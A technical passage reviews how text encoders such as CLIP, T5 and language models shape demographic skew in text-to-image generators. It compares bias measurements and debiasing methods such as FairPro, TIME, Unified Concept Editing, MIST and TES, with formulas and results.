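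The researchers also wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, such as counting, spatial relations, lettering and rare words. Raters saw eight pictures from each of two models and chose the better set or neither. They preferred the T5 version for image quality and, in all 11 categories, for how well the pictures matched the prompt.

The MS-COCO results alone gave developers no reason to give up CLIP. The CLIP score is a poor test for this choice because it can miss the same distinctions that the encoder misses. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to two prompts that differ only in word order, a generator that relies on CLIP will confuse them, and the mistake will hardly lower the CLIP score. Saharia and colleagues also warn that CLIP is ineffective at counting.

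But the result doesn't prove the metric was at fault. FID, which doesn't normally involve CLIP, showed no difference either. MS-COCO captions may be so easy that both encoders handled them equally well. The move to DrawBench changed both the prompts and the judges, so computing CLIP scores for the DrawBench pictures would help separate the two explanations.

T5-XXL is also much larger than CLIP's text encoder, so the comparison does not show that training only on text makes an encoder better. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the denoiser did, so the raters may have preferred T5-XXL's results because of its size.

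Imagen was not free of CLIP's influence in any case. About 400 million of its 860 million training pairs came from LAION's CLIP-filtered data.

### CLIP alongside T5

Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5-XXL to the two CLIP text encoders of SDXL. During training, Esser and colleagues randomly left out each encoder's output 46.3% of the time. If they did so independently for each encoder, all three were missing in 0.463³, or about 10%, of the training examples. The network learned from those examples to predict noise without a prompt, as classifier-free guidance requires, and from the rest to work with any combination of encoders. A user with too little memory for T5 can therefore leave it out.

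The researchers compared pictures made with and without T5. The version without it won 50% of comparisons on aesthetics, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on written text, where 50% would be a tie. T5 therefore mattered most for spelling, and the CLIP encoders were enough for much of the rest. T5 may help more with long prompts than these averages show.

The same feature could be used to test for stereotypes. A tester could generate 1,000 images of nurses with only the CLIP encoders, generate another 1,000 from the same starting noise with only T5, and count the women in each set. The denoiser and its training images would be the same in both runs. However, the network trained with T5 alone on about 12% of examples, compared with 36% for one or both CLIP encoders without T5, so the T5 images might be poorer, which might affect the count.

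FLUX.1 gives CLIP a smaller role. T5 supplies a vector for every token, while CLIP supplies a single "pooled" vector for the whole prompt. FLUX.1 combines the pooled vector with the signal for the noise level, so it can affect the entire picture. Changing the pooled vector alone can steer the result. During training, CLIP compares the same vector, after a final projection, with images, so tests of CLIP's associations between texts and images are fairly relevant to this vector.

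Many users never moved to these hybrids. SDXL, which has only CLIP text encoders, was still widely used in September 2025, according to Mizutani and colleagues. They attribute this to its licence and modest hardware needs.

### Language models as text encoders

A large language model computes a vector for each token of a text and uses these vectors to predict the next token. An image generator can use the vectors without the predictions. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the language models in four such systems. The table includes these four, the hybrids, and two systems that Mizutani and colleagues describe.

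| Generator | Text encoder | Contains a CLIP text encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Yes |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | Yes |
| oboro | T5 | No |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma 2 | No |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | No |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | No |
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL | No |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral Small | No |

The language models have associations of their own. Gemma 2 can learn from written text that nurses are usually women. Qwen2.5-VL was trained on images as well as text, so it can also link words with people's appearance, as CLIP does. Replacing CLIP therefore exchanges one set of associations for another, and the two sets probably overlap.

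CLIP can also remain in parts of the process that the table leaves out. For the generator in *Yuan-TecSwin*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) discarded image-text pairs with a similarity below 0.20 in a multilingual CLIP model. Esser and colleagues used CLIP score and a version of FID that uses CLIP's image features instead of Inception's to compare 61 ways of training a generator. These differed in the loss and the noise levels used in training, so the choice among them may have had little effect on who appears in the pictures.

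### Are the newer systems less stereotyped?

Park and colleagues compared four systems that use language models (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with four hybrids (two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of FLUX.1). All four hybrids include a CLIP text encoder, so the study also compares systems that have one with systems that don't.

The test had 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail. The simplest named only an occupation, such as "a botanist". The second level added one characteristic, as in "an Asian botanist", and the third added an activity, such as listening to music. The fourth used a language model to expand the occupation into a long description. Each system generated ten images per prompt, and Llama 3.2, a model that can answer questions about images, classified the people by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Characteristics stated in the prompt did not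 count towards the score.

The researchers scored how far the pictures departed from equal shares for all groups. In its usual form, scaled to run from 0 to 1, this measure is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\lVert \hat p-u\rVert}{\sqrt{1-1/K}}$$

p̂ lists each of the K groups' share of the pictures, and u lists equal shares of 1/K. The score is 1 if everyone belongs to the same group. With the three gender categories used in the study, nine men and one woman would score 0.85, and five men and five women would score 0.5 because the third category is empty. A generator that chose among the groups at random would score about 0.3 on ten pictures, because they rarely divide evenly among the groups. High scores in this test are therefore partly due to the measure.

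The systems with language models were more skewed on average at every level of detail, and Qwen-Image was the most skewed of all. The researchers repeated the test on six of the systems with two other judges and with different age groups:

| Generator | Judged by InternVL3 | Judged by GPT-4o | With different age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.699 |
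| FLUX.1-dev | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.685 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.867 | 0.897 | 0.728 |

Qwen-Image scored worst each time, but SANA did not always score worse than the hybrids. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average gap between the hybrids and the language-model systems was 0.066. The two versions of FLUX.1 differed by 0.080 and the two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 0.060, even though the models in each pair use the same text encoders. Differences in training or size can evidently change the score as much as switching from a hybrid to a language model.

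The study doesn't show that language models make pictures more stereotyped, because the systems also differ in their training images and denoisers. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since SANA has 4.8 billion parameters and FLUX.1 has 12 billion. But the results are evidence against the idea that removing CLIP's text encoder removes the skew. So are Friedrich and colleagues' multilingual tests, which included generators with text-only encoders.

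Skew also increased as the prompts became more detailed. For "a female civil engineer", the systems often drew white women with blonde hair, so specifying one characteristic can introduce others. At the fourth level, some of the skew came from the language model that wrote the prompts. It gave a cab driver "his weathered face" and made a home health aide a woman in her late 40s, although the original prompts mentioned neither gender nor age. Every generator in the test received these descriptions, so if the scoring treated the added details as unspecified, part of the skew was already in the prompts.

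Park and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which the more skewed systems followed prompts better. They measured how well systems followed prompts by CLIP score, which can be higher for stereotyped pictures, as Kuchlous and colleagues showed with photos of doctors and nurses. Part of the trade-off may therefore come from the metric.

### Changing only the encoder

A fairer comparison would train the same generator with different encoders. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *GRAN-TED* to find out which encoders give the best pictures. They trained the two-billion-parameter design of Lumina-Image 2.0 from scratch once for each encoder or way of extracting its vectors, keeping the training images, the number of steps and everything else the same.

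On GenAI-Bench, which measures how well images match complex prompts, the version with UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5, scored 54.7, while versions with language models scored between 71.2 and 77.4. The highest-scoring version used GRAN-TED, an encoder the researchers made by further training the language model Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about images and videos.

Two systems with the same language model may give the denoiser outputs from different layers, which also affects the score. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score rose from 71.2 to 75.5 when the generator received an average over all the model's layers instead of only the last.

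None of the generators in this comparison used a CLIP encoder, but the researchers did include AltCLIP, a multilingual member of the CLIP family, in a text-only test. In each trial, an encoder embeds a detailed caption and four statements, and it is right if the one true statement has the embedding most similar to the caption's. AltCLIP was right 47.2% of the time with its last layer, compared with 44.6% for UMT5-XXL, between 53% and 56% for most of the language models, and 25% for random guessing. CLIP-style training is therefore not always worse than T5-style training, although UMT5 is not the T5 that Imagen and Stable Diffusion 3 use.

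Li and colleagues scored how well the pictures matched the prompts and how good they looked, but not who appeared in them. Their method would suit a bias test well, because training one image generator took about 50 hours in their setup and they tested two closely related models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, of which only the second was also trained on images. To measure how much an encoder's training on images adds to the gender skew, researchers could train two generators that differ only in which of these models they use, then count the women and men in their pictures. A third generator with CLIP's text encoder would allow a direct comparison.

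### System prompts and FairPro

Unlike systems with CLIP, those with language models usually put a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's words. SANA uses an instruction to write an "enhanced prompt" with details such as colours, textures and spatial relationships, while Qwen-Image uses one to describe the objects and background. Earlier tokens affect the vectors of later ones, as in CLIP's text encoder, so the instruction changes the vectors for the user's words even if the model never writes a new prompt.

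Park and colleagues tested whether these instructions add stereotypes. For each occupation o, they measured

$$B(o)=\cos(g_m,o)-\cos(g_f,o)$$

where g<sub>m</sub> is the average embedding of words such as "man" and "his", and g<sub>f</sub> is that of their female counterparts. With the system prompt, the occupations had an average similarity of 0.712 with the male words and 0.682 with the female ones. Without it, the figures were 0.705 and 0.692, so the gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.013.

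They also had the language model turn its vectors for neutral prompts back into text. The text often contained gendered words, but it did so much less often without the system prompt. Its demographic details matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. If 70% of the texts and 70% of the pictures were about men, they would agree on gender 58% of the time even with no connection between them. The researchers used the text only as a probe, since not every system generates pictures from rewritten text.

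In the pictures themselves, removing the system prompt made little difference:

| | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Average, including appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, original system prompt | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.826 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image, no system prompt | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.809 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-Image, FairPro | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5, original system prompt | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.828 | 0.876 |
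| SANA 1.5, no system prompt | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.799 | 0.867 |
| SANA 1.5, FairPro | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.790 |

Gender bias in SANA's pictures rose slightly, so most of the bias must come from the language model's own associations, the denoiser or its training images.

FairPro, the researchers' remedy, replaces the fixed system prompt with one written for each user prompt. The language model considers which stereotypes the user's prompt might lead to, then writes a system prompt to vary whatever the user didn't specify. For "a male art teacher", the pictures should still show men, but their ethnicity and clothes can vary. The generator needs no further training, and the extra step takes about 1.6 seconds.

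The gain depends on tailoring the instruction. A fixed request for fairness slightly increased bias on simple prompts, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. FairPro lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746. Overall GenEval results hardly changed, so the generators could still draw the requested objects and colours.

FairPro leaves a lot of skew. If the bias measure has its usual form, Qwen-Image's remaining gender score of 0.816 corresponds to a split between 80/20 and 90/10. Age skew barely improved. Aiming for equal shares is also a choice, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context.

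Like OpenAI's fix for DALL-E 2, FairPro works around the associations without removing them from the model, so anyone who runs an open generator with its original system prompt still gets the skew.

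## Removing associations by editing embeddings and cross-attention

Retraining a generator on balanced pictures is expensive, so researchers have tried to change the associations in generators that are already trained. Some methods change the vectors that the text encoder produces, and others change the matrices that the denoiser's cross-attention layers apply to those vectors. Most of them reduce gender skew for the occupations they target, but the size of the reduction varies a lot between tests, several of which use CLIP to judge the result.

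### Changing the prompt's vectors

If CLIP's embeddings of "a man" and "a woman" differ mainly along one direction, removing that direction from every embedding should remove gender. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, took this idea from earlier work on word embeddings. They put the embeddings of prompts that name the unwanted attribute into the columns of a matrix A and multiply each text embedding by

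$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

For example, if the gender direction is (1, 0), the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). A few prompts can't fully capture gender, so the researchers adjust the matrix until pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" get similar embeddings.

Removing gender from the vectors doesn't make the denoiser draw equal numbers of women and men, because it still draws whatever it learned to draw for similar vectors. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, tested the projection on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 83 occupations. When the prompt asked for a woman, 99.64% of the pictures showed a man. The projection had apparently removed the gender the user requested along with the stereotype, and the denoiser then drew men by default.

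Wu and colleagues' own method makes a smaller change. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. The researchers trained one on the text encoder's vectors for 257,478 short biographies, labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. For each occupation P, they subtracted the average features h of the women's biographies from those of the men's:

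$$\Delta h^{(P)} = \mu_{\text{male}}^{(P)} - \mu_{\text{female}}^{(P)}$$

When a prompt names the occupation, the program subtracts a small multiple of this difference from the vector for the job title. For an occupation outside the 28, it uses a weighted average of the known differences.

This kept the gender that users asked for but barely changed the gender balance when they didn't specify one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the more common gender made up 85.18% of the pictures for an average occupation before the change and 83.49% after it. With ten pictures per occupation, the difference was 14 pictures out of 830. If each picture were equally likely to show either gender, the figure would be about 62%. Wu and colleagues report a larger drop in SDXL, of over 6%, but the Inception Score, a measure of quality and variety, also fell from 13.79 to 10.25. The CLIP score did not reflect this decline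 and rose slightly.

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, add an attribute instead of removing one. They take K = 10 occupations, compare the embedding of each prompt t with and without a word such as "female", and average the differences:

$$v_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\bigl[E(t_k\oplus A)-E(t_k)\bigr]$$

For each picture, the program picks an attribute at random from the desired distribution and adds its vector to the prompt's embedding, multiplied by a chosen strength. In FLUX.1-dev, the researchers changed only CLIP's pooled vector and left T5's vectors alone. They tested four occupations that they had not used to compute the differences, with 100 pictures each, and measured diversity by entropy:

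$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_N p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of group i and N is the number of groups. H is 0 if everyone belongs to the same group and 1 if all groups are equally common. A gender score of 0.08 means that about 99 of 100 pictures show the same gender.

| | Gender, default | Gender, gender vectors | Gender, combined vectors | Race, default | Race, gender vectors | Race, combined vectors |
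|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Nurse | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

The combined vectors stand for a race and a gender together, such as "black female". Nurses were the hardest to balance, perhaps because the strength the researchers used throughout, 1.25, was too low for them. In a separate test, pictures of nurses switched to showing men only at about 1.5, while pictures of carpenters switched to showing women at 0.75. At strengths above 3, the pictures stopped looking like the occupation.

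CLIP's pooled vector can therefore determine a person's gender and race in FLUX.1-dev even when T5 receives the original prompt. As with *LightFair*, which fine-tunes the text encoder, a successful correction doesn't show that CLIP caused the original skew. The pooled vector also affects the whole picture, and Sambandham and Schön warn that the method could therefore give everyone in "a team of doctors" the same gender and race.

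### Rewriting the cross-attention matrices

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduces TIME, a method that edits W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>, the matrices that produce the keys and values, and leaves the text encoder unchanged. TIME takes a short prompt such as "a doctor" and a more specific one such as "a female doctor". In the longer prompt, the vector for "doctor" already reflects the preceding word "female".

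Let c<sub>i</sub> be the vector of a token in the short prompt and c<sub>i</sub>* the vector of the same token in the longer one. The old matrix W gives the target v<sub>i</sub>* = Wc<sub>i</sub>*. TIME looks for a new matrix W′ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert W'c_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2$$

The first part pulls the output for the short prompt towards the target. The second part adds up the squared changes to all entries of the matrix, so a larger λ keeps W′ closer to W. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W′ is zero:

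$$\sum_i(W'c_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\lambda(W'-W)=0$$

Moving the terms with W′ to one side gives

$$W'\Bigl(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\lambda I\Bigr)=\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top+\lambda W$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W'=\Bigl(\lambda W+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

This edit takes one calculation per matrix and no training. Orgad and colleagues edited all the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which hold 2.2% of its parameters, in about 0.4 seconds.

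For a single vector c of length one, the solution simplifies to

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wc)\,c^\top}{1+\lambda},\qquad W'c=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,Wc+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,v^*$$

With λ = 0.1, the researchers' usual setting, the new output is 9% the old value and 91% the target. If one number in the output is 0.20 for "doctor" and 0.80 for "female doctor", the edit changes the number for "doctor" to 0.75.

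The edit also affects other prompts. The output for another unit vector u moves by (c·u)/(1 + λ) times the difference v* − Wc. If "teacher" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "doctor", its output moves by 73% of the full difference, and a value of 0.30 becomes 0.74. Correcting a male default for doctors can therefore strengthen a female default for teachers. Raising λ reduces this side effect but also weakens the intended edit.

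Orgad and colleagues measured both effects with 104 edits, such as changing "a dog" to "a green dog", and had CLIP classify the pictures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt ("a dog") shows the new feature | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompt ("a puppy") shows the new feature | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Neighbouring prompt ("a cat") keeps its usual look | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edit worked for many other wordings, but it also changed many pictures that should have stayed the same. FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88, so a developer who checked only these overall measures would not have noticed the green cats.

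Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the general penalty with a list of prompts to protect. E is the list of concepts to edit and P the list to preserve:

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W'c_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W'c_j-Wc_j\rVert^2$$

The solution has the same form as TIME's:

$$W'=\Bigl(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}Wc_jc_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

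If "teacher" is on the second list, its output can stay near 0.30 while the output for "doctor" moves to 0.80. With many entries, the solution becomes a compromise between them, and the output for a prompt on neither list can still change.

To balance several attributes at once, Gandikota and colleagues set the target to

$$v^*=W\bigl[c+\alpha_1a_1+\alpha_2a_2+\dots+\alpha_pa_p\bigr]$$

where a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>p</sub> are the vectors for words such as "white", "Asian" and "Black". The right weights α aren't known in advance. The program therefore generates pictures, measures each group's share, adjusts the weights, edits the matrices and repeats. Once all shares for an occupation are within five percentage points of the goal, it moves the occupation to the protected list, so that later edits don't undo the correction.

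Large numbers of edits damage the model. The researchers tested this by erasing artists' styles, which uses the same formula with a neutral word such as "art" as the target. FID rose from 14.49 for the original model to 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500. After 500 erasures, the CLIP score had also fallen from about 31 to 21.

Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024), in *MIST*, reduce the side effects without a list of protected prompts. They observed that replacing only the end marker's vector could change one feature of a person, such as lipstick or race, and leave the rest of the face much the same. This fits the earlier finding that the end marker and padding carry much of a prompt's colour information. MIST therefore adjusts the matrices using only the end markers of "a nurse" and, say, "a male nurse". For combinations of attributes, it puts the differences Δ between the neutral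 end marker and those of L more specific prompts into one objective:

$$\bigl\lVert W'[\Delta^{(1)}\ \dots\ \Delta^{(L)}]\bigr\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

The first part shrinks the differences between the neutral prompt and all the specific prompts at once, so the program doesn't have to correct gender first and then race. It stops when CLIP finds equal shares in 200 pictures. According to CLIP, this produced roughly equal shares for most combinations of race, gender and age. Yesiltepe and colleagues advise caution about the results for race because CLIP is biased when it classifies race.

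They also measured how much editing some occupations changed the pictures generated for nine others. MIST changed the pixels least for most of the nine, and for chief executives the change was about half as large as with Unified Concept Editing or TIME. But a small pixel difference can still include a change in who is pictured, because a face takes up few pixels in a wide shot of an office.

### Using CLIP to correct the skew

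In July 2026, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, went back to changing the prompt's vectors, but with CLIP checking the picture as it takes shape. Their method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), begins with a rough preview for each starting noise. CLIP ranks the previews by how male or female they look, and the program assigns half of them to each gender. Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture I and adjusts the prompt's vectors by Δe to lower

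$$L=-\lambda_1\ln\frac{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau}+e^{s_{\text{opp}}/\tau}}+\lambda_2\bigl[1-\text{sim}(I,T)\bigr]+\gamma\lVert\Delta e\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the picture's CLIP similarity to the assigned gender, s<sub>target</sub>, with its similarity to the other gender, s<sub>opp</sub>. The second rewards similarity to the original prompt T, and the third limits how much the vectors change.

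This is CLIP guidance applied to the text vectors instead of the pixels. The denoiser still generates the image, which probably prevents many of the strange textures that appear when a program changes pixels directly. CLIP's stereotypes could work against the correction, because the second term may give a higher score to an image of a male chief executive than to an equally good image of a female one. This effect seems to have been weak, since the gender skew was 0.25 with the second term and 0.26 without it.

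The table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A score of 0 means equal shares. For gender, Yesiltepe and colleagues use the difference between the two shares as the score, so 0.86 means a split of 93% to 7%. Their column gives the average for nine occupations. Kim and colleagues used six occupations and the scores from *LightFair*.

| | Gender, Yesiltepe and colleagues | Gender, Kim and colleagues | Race, Kim and colleagues |
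|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| TIME | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| MIST | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| LightFair | – | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| TES | – | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The two tests' results differ most for Unified Concept Editing, which removed two thirds of the gender skew in one and none in the other. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues used the prompt "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person", where the added words bring in vectors that an edit to "doctor" doesn't target. The tests also used different occupations and classifiers. In both papers, the researchers' own method scored best, which is common when researchers set up the comparison themselves. Kim and colleagues may have copied some of their results instead of repeating the tests, because their scores for the unedited model and LightFair match those in LightFair's paper.

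The projection by Chuang and colleagues also gave inconsistent results. It lowered the average gender skew from 0.86 to 0.61 in Yesiltepe and colleagues' test and from 0.85 to 0.43 in Kim and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

TES reduced gender skew in version 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26 and racial skew from 0.63 to 0.15. Generating a picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2. Kim and colleagues present an improved FID as evidence of realism, but their reference images came from the balanced FairFace dataset. More balanced pictures would be closer to that set even if they looked no more realistic.

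They also report that TES works with the shorter wording "a photo of a doctor", where gender skew in version 2.1 fell from 0.73 to 0.19. However, every "before" figure is identical to the one for version 1.5 with the original wording. That is probably a mistake, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### What the edits miss

Someone has to name an association before any of these methods can remove it, and the tests mostly cover occupations, gender and a few racial groups. An edit that balances "scientist" may not balance "scientist with intense focus", and it wouldn't affect the pink toys for girls or the run-down house of the African man unless someone included them. Prompts also have to be listed to be protected from unwanted changes. According to Yesiltepe and colleagues, when Unified Concept Editing corrects one profession, it protects the rest of a list of 225 professions, but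 other kinds of prompts may still change.

Correcting one attribute can shift another. When Sambandham and Schön used only gender vectors, racial diversity among firefighters fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in FLUX.1-dev. Across the two generators they tested, racial diversity fell in four of eight cases, rose in three and stayed the same in one. Many of these changes are only a few pictures out of 100, so they are better evidence that such shifts can happen than that they follow a pattern.

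Work on CLIP's image encoder provides similar evidence. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads (small units within the encoder's layers) that respond to gender. They replaced the output of each of four heads in an OpenCLIP model with that head's average over all images. The share of female doctors that the model labelled as nurses fell from 78.2% to 55.3%, but the model's accuracy for actual nurses also fell, by 5.4 percentage points. Removing the most influential of the four heads slightly increased age bias among guards. The experiment tested classification rather than image generation, but it suggests CLIP doesn't store gender separately from occupation and age.

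Measuring bias with CLIP can hide some of the bias that remains. Suppose CLIP mistakes one in ten female chief executives for men because of their suits, but never mistakes a man for a woman. A program that stops when CLIP counts 50% women would stop when about 56% are women. TIME's measurements and MIST's stopping rule both used CLIP. Sambandham and Schön, and Kim and colleagues, instead counted people with a classifier trained on FairFace. That classifier also makes errors, but it wasn't trained on captions as CLIP was.

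TES increases a picture's CLIP similarity to "a female person", and the earlier experiments with this kind of loss produced sexualised women. TES may therefore also make women look more stereotyped, which a count of women and men would not reveal.

An edit may hide an association without removing it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) found that concepts removed by such methods can still be recovered.

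### What should the shares be?

Most of these researchers aim for equal shares. Sambandham and Schön call the right distribution for each occupation "subjective and non-trivial" and choose equal shares for that reason, following earlier work. Yesiltepe and colleagues also aim for equal shares, and Kim and colleagues' method uses them by default but accepts other targets. Gandikota and colleagues let the person making the edit set the ratios.

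Equal shares are easy to compute and don't require anyone to decide how many women a profession ought to have. But they depend on which groups a paper lists. The target for Asian people is 25% in Sambandham and Schön, who use four racial groups, 33% in Kim and colleagues, who use three, and 17% in Yesiltepe and colleagues, who use six. Only two of the three papers set a separate target for Indian people.

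Labour statistics are the obvious alternative target, because a generator that matched them would not exaggerate existing imbalances. None of these editing papers uses them this way, although Abdel Magid and colleagues tested scorers against US employment patterns. The choice of target greatly affects the measured bias. If 88% of a country's nurses were women, a generator that reproduced this exactly would have a gender skew of 0.76 on the usual scale, about as bad as unedited Stable Diffusion. The statistics also differ between countries and change over time, and matching them would keep women rare in pictures of jobs from which employers have long excluded them.

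Park and colleagues, who developed FairPro, argue that the right distribution depends on context. A school that wants a poster to encourage girls to become engineers needs different pictures from a historian illustrating a shipyard in 1910. An edit to the matrices applies the same correction to both. Methods that work during generation can choose a new target for each prompt, but they have to guess what the user wants.

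The case for equal shares is strongest when the prompt gives no context and the user wants several pictures, because a varied set lets the user choose. It is weaker when the prompt implies a particular time or place. A user who requests a single picture doesn't see a distribution, and the target only determines how often each group appears across many requests.
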